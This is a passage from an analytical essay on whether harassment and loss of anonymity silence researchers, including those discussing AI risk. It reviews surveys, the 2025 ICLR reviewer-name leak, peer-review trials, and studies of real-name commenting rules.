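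But the people who withdraw may differ from those who become more vocal. In Finland, academics were more likely to censor themselves if they were women or had suffered more frequent or severe harassment, and less likely if they felt their colleagues supported them. A field could therefore keep as many public speakers as before while losing those with the least protection. This would matter for AI risk if, for example, the remaining speakers were mostly famous professors and company executives.

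According to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023), 48 per cent of the climate scientists who suffered abuse said it had made them less productive.

Some of the evidence concerns onlookers, the main focus of theories of chilling effects. A few of Nature's respondents wrote that they hesitated to discuss certain topics because they had seen others abused. In an experiment described by Tampere University, witnessing harassment made the victim's work community anxious. The clearest sign of changed behaviour comes from the UK Science Media Centre, which puts journalists in touch with scientists. It invited more than 20 scientists to a briefing on the origin of the COVID-19 virus, and all declined.

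The centre blamed fear of attack, which is plausible because scientists on both sides of that argument had received abuse. The virologist Danielle Anderson got threatening emails after she criticised an article suggesting that the virus had leaked from a laboratory, and now declines most interviews. Alina Chan received abuse for taking that possibility seriously. Some of the 20 may have been busy or felt that they lacked the right expertise, but that probably doesn't explain every refusal.

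In the Finnish data, only 24 per cent of the academics' attackers were pseudonymous or otherwise anonymous. About 43 per cent of victims knew the attacker, and the rest recognised the attacker's real name. An academic who writes under a pseudonym to avoid abuse may therefore be hiding from colleagues and acquaintances as well as strangers.

Interview studies describe the effects of harassment in more detail, but can't show how common it is. Doerfler and colleagues (2021), in *"I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job"*, interviewed academics, journalists and activists and described how harassment affected their work and private lives. They chose only people who had already experienced targeted harassment.

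Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 university communications staff from several countries. The staff were rarely targets themselves and mostly helped scientists who were. Some saw benefits in handling a backlash well, though these may be easier to see for someone whose job is to deal with hostility than for a scientist reading death threats at home.

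Abuse may also damage a scientist's reputation less than attackers hope. Mede, in *Polarized Trust in Science and Growing Public Backlash*, summarises a 2025 survey experiment in Denmark, Germany, the UK and the US in which hate speech against scientists did not reduce people's trust in them and in some cases increased support for them. Researchers who keep quiet only because they fear insults might ruin their credibility may be too pessimistic, but this finding offers little reassurance to those worried about their safety.

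The 280 scientists in the US survey, who included computer scientists, feared a government that funds their work and controls their students' visas. Over half had reviewed or changed key words in research proposals, almost half had reframed their topics, and more than a third had dropped plans for research on at least one topic. Most of these responses softened the research rather than silenced it, as Penney's conformity theory would predict. An online crowd doesn't control funding or visas, so the figures don't show how many researchers would give way to one.

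In this respect the US survey may be more relevant to AI company staff than the studies of online abuse. Employees who have spoken publicly about AI risk mention their employers far more often than they mention strangers, and an employer, like a government, can cut off someone's income. Climate scientists' opponents are mostly outside their profession, whereas critics of AI companies may face people who will later decide whether to hire them.

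### Why survey answers can mislead

Surveys about harassment tend to attract people who have experienced it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 scientists have experienced harassment. If half of them answer a survey and a tenth of the other 900 do, 50 of the 140 responses, or 36 per cent, will come from victims, although the true rate is 10 per cent. About half of the academics invited to the Finnish survey took part, which leaves less room for this error than O'Donovan's 4 per cent would.

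Surveys can also understate fear because people who worry about exposure may not trust a promise of confidentiality, and so may not respond. This is especially likely in a small field, where an employer, job title and country could be enough to identify someone. Global Witness told participants that only the polling company YouGov would hold the complete data, because the details together might identify a few of them.

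Survivor bias arises when the people worst affected have already left the group under study. Nature found most of its respondents through science media centres' lists of COVID-19 experts, and 85 per cent of them said their dealings with the media had always or mostly been positive. Someone who had stopped giving interviews after a frightening experience might have asked to come off the list, or ignored an email about the media. A survey of people who have recently published on AI risk would also miss anyone who had switched to a safer subject.

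Survey respondents may also forget minor insults, remember threats vividly and misjudge when either happened. Questions about a whole career make senior people look more exposed to abuse because they have had more years in which to experience it. This may explain part of Global Witness's finding that 49 per cent of scientists with more than ten publications had experienced abuse, compared with 24 per cent of those with fewer than six. The Finnish survey of academics covered only the previous six months, which should make its answers more reliable but produces a lower rate than a question about a whole career would.

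Even people who accurately remember being afraid may not have kept quiet. The Dutch figure of 35 per cent counts academics who feared harassment, including any who spoke publicly anyway. The 41 per cent of abused climate scientists who felt less likely to post were judging their own behaviour, and Global Witness did not count their posts. Someone who lost interest in Twitter might later blame the abuse because it sounds like a better reason.

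Researchers could check such claims by comparing scientists' posts, with their permission, before and after an attack. They would also need to track similar scientists who had not been attacked, in case everyone was posting less. The effect may be smaller than people report. Ashley Anderson of Colorado State University studied scientists who correct misinformation online and, according to Henschel, found that conflict did not deter them.

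It is also hard to say whether the problem is growing. Fähnrich, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Scholars Under Attack*, call the evidence on hostility to scientists inconclusive and say that reliable comparisons over time are hardly possible. Researchers have mostly used case studies and interviews, and they define hostility differently. A rise in news stories about harassment could reflect more attacks, more willingness to report them, or more interest from journalists.

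### Measuring self-censorship with a list experiment

A list experiment lets people admit something sensitive without telling the researcher that it applies to them. Researchers randomly divide their sample into two groups. They show the first group four harmless statements, such as:

- I have lived in more than one country.
- I have reviewed papers for a conference this year.
- I own a bicycle.
- I have taught an undergraduate course.

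One group sees four statements, and each person reports only how many are true of them. A second group sees the same four and a fifth, "I have withheld a view on AI risk for fear of attack," and again each person reports only the total.

Suppose the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1. Because the researchers formed the groups at random, the four harmless statements should contribute about 1.8 to both averages. The remaining 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, which implies that 30 per cent of the second group have withheld a view. These numbers are invented, and a real survey might find a much higher or lower share.

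Someone who answers "two" does not reveal which two statements are true of them. The protection fails for anyone who answers "five", because all five statements must then be true. Researchers can make this rare by including a harmless statement that is true of very few people.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual totals typically differ from the average by about one, two groups of 500 would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the estimate of 30 per cent could mean anything from 18 to 42 per cent. A survey as large as O'Donovan's, split into two groups, would reduce the margin to about 6 points. Asking 1,000 people directly would give a margin of only 3 points, but the result would be unreliable if many of them lied.

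Researchers could find out how many people lie by asking a third group the sensitive question directly. If 10 per cent of that group admitted to withholding a view and the list experiment implied 30 per cent, about two-thirds of those who censor themselves would be hiding that fact even in a confidential survey. That would be a good reason to distrust direct surveys. If the two figures were similar, researchers could use the simpler direct question in future.

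The fifth statement in this example needs more careful wording. Some people would count a harsh review as an "attack", while others would think only of threats. The statement also covers a whole career, and combines people who hide their alarm about AI with people who hide their doubts about the danger. A better version might read: "In the past year I decided not to say publicly that AI is more dangerous than most of my colleagues think, because I feared threats or harassment." Another group could see the same statement with "less dangerous", and a third could see one about punishment by an employer. Each version would need its own large group, so a study that covered every view of the risk and every kind of fear would need thousands of participants.

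The method also depends on people counting honestly and not letting the fifth statement change how they answer the other four. Some may notice that the fifth statement differs from the others and give a low total to be safe, which would make self-censorship look rarer than it is.

A list experiment would suit AI company staff particularly well, because even a leak or a subpoena would reveal only each person's total.

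## What happens when anonymous reviewers are named

Surveys of self-censorship rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour. Peer review provides more direct evidence, because AI researchers regularly criticise each other's work anonymously, and in November 2025 a software flaw exposed the identities of thousands of them. Researchers have also run trials that chose at random which reviewers to name.

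### Anonymous review and OpenReview

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which choose papers by peer review. Typically three or four other researchers score each submission and comment on it. Most major AI conferences use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. An area chair, who knows the reviewers' names, weighs their opinions and recommends whether to accept the paper.

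Many conferences run this process on OpenReview, a website set up in 2013. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is unusually open, letting anyone read the submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers, and comment with or without giving a name. Only the reviewers' names stay hidden. Once the first reviews are out, authors write rebuttals, and reviewers can change their scores in response.

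In August and September 2025, before the leak, Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people, mostly authors and reviewers at recent machine-learning conferences, for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). About a third of reviewers feared being identified if a conference published their reviews, and senior researchers were about as worried as junior ones. Most reviewers said publicity made no difference to how critical they were, while 6 per cent said they were less critical when reviews might become public and 12 per cent said they were more critical. In the small group who feared identification most strongly, 26 per cent said they were less critical and 17 per cent said they were more critical.

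### The leak of November 2025

On the morning of 27 November 2025, someone told ICLR about a bug in OpenReview's API, which other software uses to request data from the site. The bug let people obtain the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already used it to collect the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45 per cent of the total. Just after noon, ICLR learned that this dataset was circulating online. It demanded that websites take the data down, and by 1 December all the public copies it knew of were offline.

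Early on 28 November, ICLR's organisers found that a commenter had posted the reviewers' names under 600 papers. OpenReview blocked the commenter, and the organisers stopped all public comments.

Other people used the names in private. ICLR heard of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and discovered that third parties had harassed, intimidated and tried to bribe multiple reviewers. In a March 2026 retrospective, ICLR wrote that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores and that many of the cases came from people outside its community. ICLR didn't say how many reviewers were affected or what the outsiders wanted.

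The organisers also couldn't be sure when the pressure had started. They had reports that people might have exploited the bug as early as 11 November, and later concluded that it dated from the start of the rebuttal period. Any score that had changed since then was suspect. Starting again with new reviewers would have created too much work, so within two days of learning about the bug they did three things:

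- They froze the discussion, so that nobody could influence reviewers any further.
- They restored all reviews and scores to how they had been before the discussion began.
- They gave every paper a new area chair, whose name the attackers would not know.

The new chairs had extra time and could consult two colleagues on difficult papers. ICLR and OpenReview banned the person who had spread the names. ICLR also rejected the submissions of community members it found had colluded with, threatened or harassed others.

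Other conferences were less affected. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reported that the leak had exposed senior decision-makers on nine papers in its language-technology review system. The organizers replaced them to reduce the risk of retaliation for a negative verdict, although they had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* threatened the conference's maximum penalties for doxxing, harassment or retaliation, and ACL warned of multi-year bans. Such penalties may deter researchers who need to publish at these conferences, but they have little effect on outsiders.

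ICLR's response also cut short legitimate debate, and may have interrupted far more discussion than the intimidation did. The freeze applied to all 18,054 reviewers that year, including those whose names had never leaked. Reviewers persuaded by a good rebuttal lost their new scores, as did any who had given in to threats.

### Whether pressure changed the scores

The most useful evidence would be a record of how scores changed between 11 and 27 November. A brief search found no independent analysis of these changes, and the scores now public don't show them because ICLR rolled them back.

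A rise in scores would not be suspicious by itself. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) found in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that reviewers raised 30 per cent of their scores during the previous year's discussion and lowered only 1.5 per cent. The reviewers most likely to raise a score were those who had scored a paper well below its other reviewers. Authors who were bullying reviewers would presumably target the same people, so it would be hard to tell from the scores whether a reviewer had been persuaded or pressured.

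OpenReview may be able to tell them apart. It used its server logs to identify the papers the bug had exposed at ACL Rolling Review. With similar records for ICLR, it could take papers with similar first scores and compare those whose reviewers someone had looked up with those whose reviewers nobody had looked up. If scores rose more in the first group, pressure or collusion would be a likely cause.

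After making its decisions, ICLR found that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that of earlier years, and took this as a sign that its response had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it could hide errors on individual papers that cancelled each other out. Arbuzov and colleagues found that in ordinary years, about three in ten of the papers that weren't withdrawn had one reviewer whose score was well below the others. When that reviewer relented, 53 per cent of the papers were accepted, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. In 2026 the new area chairs had to guess which of these reviewers would have changed their minds. ICLR's finding also provides little evidence of how many reviewers gave in to pressure, because the reset erased the scores that pressure would have changed.

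It is equally hard to tell whether the leak discouraged people from reviewing. By early November 2026, reviewers had posted 125,048 reviews for the next ICLR, compared with 76,139 for the whole of the previous one. But submissions had more than doubled. ICLR also limited authors to one paper each unless their other papers came with an eligible reviewer, which gave researchers who wanted to publish a strong reason to review even if the leak had frightened them.

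### A trial among AI researchers

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested a milder form of exposure at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Papers and reviewers were randomly divided into two groups. Reviewers of the same paper could see each other's names during discussion in one group but not in the other. Authors did not learn the reviewers' names in either group.

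Reviewers posted slightly more when their names were hidden, averaging 0.53 posts per paper rather than 0.46. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. Most of the drop came from senior reviewers, whose average fell from 0.49 to 0.40 when they were named. Students and postdoctoral researchers posted almost equally often in both groups (0.58 and 0.57). This doesn't fit the explanation that reviewers feared powerful colleagues, because that fear should have made junior reviewers post less when named.

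Named senior reviewers seemed to have more influence, although they wrote less. Rastogi and colleagues looked at papers with both senior and junior reviewers, and checked whose original score was closest to the final decision. A senior reviewer's score was closest 50 per cent of the time when names were visible and 40 per cent when they were hidden. Some of this gap may be due to chance, since the group with visible names included more senior reviewers (181 against 169). The rest could reflect deference to status or sensible trust in experience. The trial can't separate these, because nobody knows which papers deserved to be accepted.

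Hiding names did not make reviewers ruder. A language model rated the politeness of each post from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.73 with names hidden and 3.71 with names visible. This counts against the idea that anonymity alone makes people behave badly, but the researchers overseeing each discussion could see everyone's names in both groups, so the anonymous reviewers were still accountable to them.

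In a follow-up survey, reviewers whose names were visible felt no less comfortable expressing their opinions, though only 132 people answered that part. Twelve of 167 respondents said they had at some point experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers knew each other's names. In some cases a reviewer had apparently passed colleagues' names to the authors, who then pressured them for a favourable review. Something similar happened on a larger scale at ICLR, but there a software bug had exposed the names.

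### Medical trials of signed reviews

Medical journals have gone further and shown reviewers' names to authors or the public. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews*, ran a trial at the BMJ, a leading British medical journal. Each paper went to two reviewers. The trial's organizers asked one, chosen at random, to be named to the paper's authors, while the other stayed anonymous. A psychiatry journal then ran a similar trial with reviewers who had agreed in advance to sign.

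By the time of a later BMJ trial, authors already knew who had reviewed their papers. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) therefore tested the effect of warning reviewers that their signed reports might also appear on the journal's website.

In all three trials, editors who didn't know which group a review came from scored its quality from 1 to 5.

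| | BMJ, name shown to authors | Psychiatry journal, name shown to authors | BMJ, signed review posted online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 3.06 anonymous, 3.09 named | 3.14 anonymous, 3.35 named | No significant difference |
| Advice on publication | No significant difference | 33% of anonymous and 18% of named reviewers advised rejection | No significant difference |
| Time spent | No significant difference | About 24 minutes longer when named | 25 minutes longer when warned of posting |
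| Reluctance | 23% declined if anonymous, 35% if named | 24% refused to sign or did not reply | 55% of those invited declined, both groups combined |

Naming reviewers did not make their reviews noticeably worse, and may have improved them a little. Even the psychiatry journal's gain of 0.21 was about half of what its editors considered important. Its named reviewers were more courteous, scoring 4.51 out of 5 for tone, compared with 4.27 for anonymous reviewers. Both scores are high, so few authors in either group can have received abuse.

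Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the results of several such trials. Naming reviewers improved the quality of reviews slightly, by 0.14 of a standard deviation, and cut the odds that they would recommend rejection by 44 per cent. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of papers, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 36 per cent. The size of the effect on rejection varied considerably between trials.

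Named reviewers may have been fairer to papers that anonymous reviewers dismissed too easily, or they may have been afraid to recommend rejection. The second explanation fits Penney's conformity theory. Deciding between them would require an independent judgement of whether the papers deserved publication, and none of the trials had one. The scale the BMJ used could not show whether a reviewer's comments were accurate.

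The 1999 trial provides the clearest sign that reviewers withdraw when they will be named. Out of 125 reviewers in each group, 44 declined when told that authors would learn their name, and 29 declined when promised anonymity. The difference was only just statistically significant. Nine of the 44 said their main reason was opposition to open review. The later trial had a higher refusal rate, 55 per cent, but no comparison group of reviewers who were approached in the ordinary way.

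These refusals also limit the findings about quality. In the psychiatry journal's trial and the later BMJ trial, everyone who wrote a review had accepted that their name might be revealed. Those most afraid of exposure had probably already dropped out, so the trials can't show how they would have written if forced to sign.

### The case for naming reviewers

Many researchers think anonymity protects careless or hostile reviewers. A week before the leak, ICLR (2025) was already responding to complaints about poor reviews that people suspected were written by language models. In free-text answers to the survey by Rao and colleagues, 61 people suggested naming all reviewers, or at least the worst offenders. Van Rooyen and colleagues list more serious abuses, in which anonymous reviewers delayed work they disagreed with or stole ideas from the papers they were judging. Authors whose careers depend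 on a decision can reasonably want to know who made it, and whether that person is a rival.

Named reviewers can also take credit for good work. *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, a defence of the BMJ's policy, adds that only a handful of reviewers a year gave open review as their reason for declining. People may object less to signing reviews once it is normal. The BMJ also invited authors and reviewers to report, in confidence, any harm caused by naming reviewers, and received one report in nearly five years.

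Some of the anger at anonymous reviewers may be anger at rejection. In the 1999 trial, authors rated the quality of reviews at an average of 2.65 out of 5 when the reviewer recommended rejection and 3.20 when the reviewer recommended publication. Editors saw almost no difference between them (3.04 and 3.14). But the critics have some evidence from the psychiatry journal, which also scored 57 reviews by people who had refused to sign. Those reviews averaged 2.78, below both groups in its trial. These people had not been assigned at random, so their refusal and their weaker reviews may have had a common cause, such as lack of time.

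Conferences can hold reviewers accountable without naming them in public. ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. It also removes reviewers who repeatedly submit poor work. Holding reviewers accountable this way resembles what Moore wanted from durable pseudonyms, but it doesn't help an author who suspects that the area chair is also biased.

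Some people responded to the leak by calling for fully open review, which would reveal authors' names as well. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, found evidence that this could favor authors from prestigious institutions. At ICLR 2026, these authors' papers tended to get higher scores, and the advantage was slightly larger when they had posted the paper online before review, where reviewers could find their names. Better-known authors may also have posted their stronger papers early, but AI reviewers showed a similar bias when the team gave them identical papers and changed only the description of the author. Anonymity can therefore protect newcomers with good arguments, as well as critics whose views are unwelcome.

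### Reviewing papers and arguing about AI risk

The ICLR leak is direct evidence that AI researchers can face harassment within days of losing their anonymity, and that some feel pressured to change a professional judgement as a result. But the reviewers were assessing papers on every topic in machine learning, not giving opinions about AI risk.

This difference affects who would want to attack each group. Reviewers may be more tempting targets for calculated pressure, because an author who frightens one into raising a score may gain a publication, while someone who frightens one commentator out of predicting extinction gains very little. People who speak publicly about AI risk are more likely to attract strangers whose anger about what they said needn't end when a conference announces its decisions.

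Someone who has agreed to review a paper has to say something about it, so fear is likely to show up as a milder verdict, but a researcher who is afraid to discuss AI risk can avoid the subject entirely. That researcher is more like the reviewers who declined the BMJ's invitation than the ones who accepted and wrote politely.

The BMJ's reviewers also knew about the exposure before they wrote, as people do on a website with a real-name policy. ICLR's reviewers expected to stay anonymous, so they were more like a pseudonymous blogger whom a newspaper unmasks. Fixing the bug did not remove the risk of being identified, because *ECHO* (2026) describes a way to link anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own submissions by content and style, without any leak.

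Timing may help explain why the BMJ heard of so little trouble. In its 1999 trial, the journal planned to name reviewers to authors only when it sent its decision, by which point threatening a reviewer could achieve nothing. It also drew on a very large pool of doctors, who were less likely to know each other than researchers in a small field. At ICLR, by contrast, names leaked while the reviewers could still change their scores. Most arguments about AI risk have no such deadline, but when a legislature is about to vote on an AI bill, for example, opponents have a reason to pressure a named expert.

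## Real-name rules and the quality of online comments

Naming peer reviewers made little difference to the quality of their reviews, but reviewers are professionals chosen by an editor. News sites are a harder test, because anyone can comment and some people do so only to provoke others. Researchers have compared comments from before and after several large sites and one government changed their rules about names.

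Real-name rules can do three things. They can make names harder to replace, so that someone a site bans can't easily come back. They can let the site find out who its users are without telling anyone else. Or they can make users show their real names to other readers. People who argue about real-name policies often mix these up.

### Two changes at the Huffington Post

The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its commenting rules twice in six months. Until December 2013, people could comment under any name and easily open more accounts. The site decided it was spending too much on policing users with several accounts, and began making new users verify themselves through Facebook. They could still comment under an invented name, but opening a second account became harder. In June 2014 the site switched to Facebook's own commenting system, which showed people's Facebook names and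 pictures. Depending on a user's settings, friends and relatives could see the comments too.

Moore, Naughton and Fredheim (2015) studied the first change, using 42 million comments. Commenting fell sharply and behaviour improved, partly because the worst offenders left and partly because other people moderated their tone. Comments fell most on subjects that attracted a lot of spam and hardly at all on some others, so much of what disappeared was probably of little value.

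Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, went on to study reasoning in all three phases, using 45 million comments. They scored each comment for "cognitive complexity", which is meant to show how far a writer considers several sides of a question and connects them. A computer works out the score by counting ten kinds of word. Seven kinds raise it:

- long words (six letters or more)
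- causal words ("because")
- words about thinking ("believe")
- words about how things ought to be ("should")
- words about hindrances ("obstacle")
- tentative words ("perhaps")
- joining words ("and")

Words that make exceptions ("except"), negations ("not") and words of certainty ("absolutely") lower the score. For each kind of word, the computer calculates how many standard deviations the comment is above or below average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). It then adds the first seven results and subtracts the other three. A comment one standard deviation above average in both causal and tentative words, and average in everything else, would score 2.

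Take two invented comments about an AI bill:

- "This law is absolutely not the answer."
- "Perhaps the law should wait, because companies believe testing takes longer."

The first comment loses points for "absolutely" and "not". The second gains points for "perhaps", "should", "because" and "believe", and because seven of its eleven words are long. But the score doesn't depend on whether the argument makes sense, and shuffling the second comment's words wouldn't change it. Commenters also lose points for noting an exception to a rule, which careful critics often do. Moore and colleagues defend the score as a stand-in for one part of good debate, giving reasons, because earlier research found that it agreed well with human readers' judgements.

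Scores were highest in the middle phase, when people had durable pseudonyms. Among 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first rule change, the average score rose by 0.24 points at the change and then rose slightly more. It fell with the switch to Facebook names. The 0.24-point rise is modest; an earlier study of the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from government and opposition parties.

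Moore and colleagues suggest that the second change altered the audience, so that a commenter who had been arguing with strangers might now be performing for friends, who are more likely to agree and less likely to ask for reasons. This is plausible, but the evidence on the second change is much weaker than on the first. The researchers could match only 8,805 people before and after it, all of whom had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. Some of them may have been commenting under their real names all along, so the loss of a pseudonym can't explain why their scores fell. The new audience or Facebook's different software might explain it.

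It is also unclear how much of the first improvement came from people changing their behaviour. Moore and colleagues put the rise across all users at about 0.6 points, but later treat it as roughly equal to the 0.24-point rise among people who stayed. If 0.6 is right, much of the rise may have come from a change in who was commenting.

Neither study showed that pseudonyms make comments more civil than real names do, although people often cite this research as proof. The first study measured behaviour, but its data ended in the month when Facebook names arrived. The second covered the Facebook phase but measured the complexity of comments, which can be high even when they are very rude.

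### Moderation behind the scenes

A former head of engineering at the Huffington Post, who worked there through all three phases, has argued online that none of the research is valid. The site's moderators and software removed large numbers of comments before the researchers could collect them. For a time, the site also hid comments without telling the people who wrote them, who could still see them when logged in. The comments the researchers collected might therefore look civil even in a period when people were writing a lot of abuse. The software had learned from millions of human decisions and kept changing. The site dropped it after moving to Facebook, which took over basic moderation.

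This is a serious objection to any comparison between the second and third phases, because the naming rules and the moderation changed at the same time. Following the same people over time doesn't solve the problem, since the site may have hidden their worst comments in one phase and left them up in another. Moore and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how moderation had changed.

The objection weakens the first result less. Constant heavy moderation could not have made scores jump in December 2013. The moderation would have had to change at about that time, and the engineer did not say that it did. Another reader suggested a general decline in online manners, which could explain the fall in the third phase but not the rise in the second. The first change therefore remains reasonable evidence that hard-to-replace names improve comments, as Friedman and Resnick's theory of cheap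 pseudonyms predicts. But all of this evidence comes from one site with unusually active moderators.

### South Korea's identity checks

From 2007, South Korea required its largest websites to verify who their users were before letting them post. The law was partly a response to doxxing around 2005, when anonymous users exposed several people's identities and attacked them viciously online. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea, the rule covered 35 sites in its first year and 153 in 2009, after the government had extended it to every site with more than 100,000 users a day.

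Users could still post under a pseudonym, without showing other readers their real names. The law was therefore a test of whether people behave better when the authorities can find them, rather than when their names are public.

The real-name law achieved very little, by the regulator's own estimate. Poynter (2012), an American journalism institute, repeated a TechCrunch report that a study by the Korea Communications Commission had found a fall of only 0.9 per cent in malicious comments. It isn't clear whether this means 0.9 per cent or 0.9 percentage points. If 10 in every 100 comments were malicious before the law, the number would have fallen to 9.91 on the first reading or 9.1 on the second, and few readers would have noticed either change.

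Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* found a more favourable result in a close study of two political forums, a portal where people used nicknames and a newspaper forum that had always shown real names. They counted posts with swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the previous year, when there was no such law.

| Forum | Year | Before | After |
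|---|---|---|---|
| Nicknames | 2007 (law began) | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Nicknames | 2006 (no law) | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Real names | 2007 (law began) | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Real names | 2006 (no law) | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Swearing fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum and did not change on the real-name forum, as one would expect if the law worked. But the bottom row is a reason for caution, because in 2006 swearing on the real-name forum fell by 1.7 percentage points with no change in the law. That is more than the drop Cho and Kim credit to the law on the nickname forum.

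They also counted slanderous expressions, such as vulgar nicknames for politicians. On the nickname forum, these fell from 31 to 23 per cent of posts according to their table, although the table's counts imply about 28 per cent.

It is also unclear whether individuals changed their behavior. In the aggregate figures, the improvement came mostly from frequent posters. But when Cho and Kim tracked people who had sworn before the law, occasional posters became less likely to swear again and the most frequent posters became more likely to. Most large Korean sites had also been checking identities at registration before 2007, so the law required nothing new of people who already had accounts and mainly reminded them that they could be traced.

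Posts on the nickname forum dropped at first, from 462 a day to 388 over three weeks, but over six months they rose well above their old level. A presidential election that December probably brought people in. The law may have deterred some users, but the election would hide that effect in these figures.

A later study, Cho and Kwon's (2015) *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the 2012 election campaign. By then the government had announced that it would repeal the law, and most of the sites had stopped checking identities. On sites that still did, 18.1 per cent of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5 per cent on the others, which is the opposite of what the law's supporters wanted. The difference doesn't show that identity checks made people ruder, because the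 sites chose whether to keep checking, and the ones that did had more very frequent commenters.

Cho and Kwon also compared people who logged in through a social media profile, which other readers could visit, with people who did not. The rate was 10.7 per cent for those who used a profile and 17 per cent for those who did not. Being visible to other readers may restrain people more than being traceable by the government. But commenters chose how to log in, and someone planning to insult a politician had good reason not to link a profile, so the difference may partly reflect who chose each option.

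### Stolen records and the end of the law

To enforce the rule, websites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, which could mean keeping them forever if nobody deleted the post. Caragliano's *Real Names and Responsible Speech* describes how this made the sites attractive to hackers. In 2011, thieves took the personal details of 35 million users of Cyworld, a social network, in a country of 49 million people. People could be exposed this way just for having an account, even if they had never annoyed anyone.

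Prosecutors were also pursuing online critics in these years. Park Dae-sung, who wrote about the economy as "Minerva", predicted the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers and posted nearly 300 entries on a Korean forum. The government said his posts had cost the country billions of dollars. Police arrested Park, who faced up to five years in prison, but a court acquitted him in April 2009. Other amateur economists could have concluded, despite the acquittal, that a pseudonym offered little protection against the state.

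On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim, but noted that the regulator's research showed no significant fall in insulting or defamatory posts. The judges thought investigators could usually trace offenders by other means, and that the law treated all citizens as "potential wrongdoers". The law also shut out foreigners and Koreans abroad who had no national registration number, and pushed Korean users towards foreign sites. Google, for example, had switched off comments on the Korean version of YouTube, and users got round this by changing their country setting.

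The court also expected many people to stay silent because they were unsure what the law prohibited, but it did not measure this chilling effect. However, Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution* that the court later upheld identity checks for message boards run by public institutions, by five votes to four.

Identity checks may improve accuracy more than civility. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares China's two most popular investment platforms, which began verifying real names at different times under a cybersecurity law. Information quality improved on the platform that started checking, relative to the one that had not yet started. This design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because anything that affected both platforms, such as a market crash, should cancel out.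 But the finding may not apply to debate on AI risk, because investors who lie about a company can face legal trouble once identified, while people who make bad forecasts about AI don't.

Real-name policies can also help people attack an opponent. Caragliano recounts how Facebook took down "We are all Khaled Said", an Egyptian page with more than 400,000 followers, during the 2010 election because its administrator used a pseudonym. The page was asking people to document electoral fraud. Governments had learned to silence activists by reporting them for breaking Facebook's name rule. Any hostile group can do the same on a site with such a rule, and the target must then reveal their real name or lose the account.

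### Facebook names at TechCrunch

In March 2011 TechCrunch, the technology news site, replaced its Disqus commenting system with Facebook's. On Disqus, people could comment anonymously, under a pseudonym or through a Facebook account. *The Impact of Anonymity in Online Communities*, by Omernick and Sood, compared about 195,000 comments from before the change with 295,000 from after it.

After the change, people used slightly fewer swear words (about 17 in every 10,000 words, down from 20) and fewer angry words. But their comments were shorter (35 words on average, down from 40) and a little less relevant to the article, judged by how many words they shared with its title and tags. The average article drew 16 comments, down from 27, but TechCrunch was publishing many more articles by then, so the same readers may have spread their comments across more of them.

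Omernick and Sood concluded that their results leaned towards banning anonymity, but their figures give less support to banning pseudonyms. Under the old system, anonymous commenters used 22 swear words per 10,000 words, while pseudonymous ones used 17, the same as the average after everyone moved to Facebook. Readers also liked the pseudonymous comments most. The comparison has the same weakness as the Huffington Post one, because the news, the readership and the staff all changed over the two and a half years it covered.

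Disqus had already been using its own data to promote pseudonyms. In 2012 it announced that 61 per cent of pseudonymous comments were positive, compared with 51 per cent of comments by identified users and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. It also said that the average pseudonymous user contributed 6.5 times as much as the average anonymous one. Omernick and Sood's data show a smaller difference in the same direction, with 4.3 comments per pseudonymous user and 2.3 per anonymous one. Disqus was competing with Facebook for websites' business, and pseudonyms set its product apart.

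In a later survey of more than 2,000 people, Disqus found that 70 per cent of those who used pseudonyms did so for privacy. It also reported that people trusted pseudonymous comments as much as named ones. Readers would have more reason to ask who was making a claim about an AI company's secret safety tests than who was commenting on a recipe or a football match, so the finding on trust may not apply to such claims.

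Other comparisons give mixed results on how much names matter. The Los Angeles Times allowed pseudonyms under its articles but used Facebook comments on its blogs, and its online managing editor called the difference in tone "night-and-day". But articles and blogs may attract different readers. Paskuda and Lewkowicz (2016), in *Does Anonymity Increase the Chance to Get Feedback?*, detected only small differences in the comments when YouTube adopted Google's real-name policy.

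### People who attack under their own names

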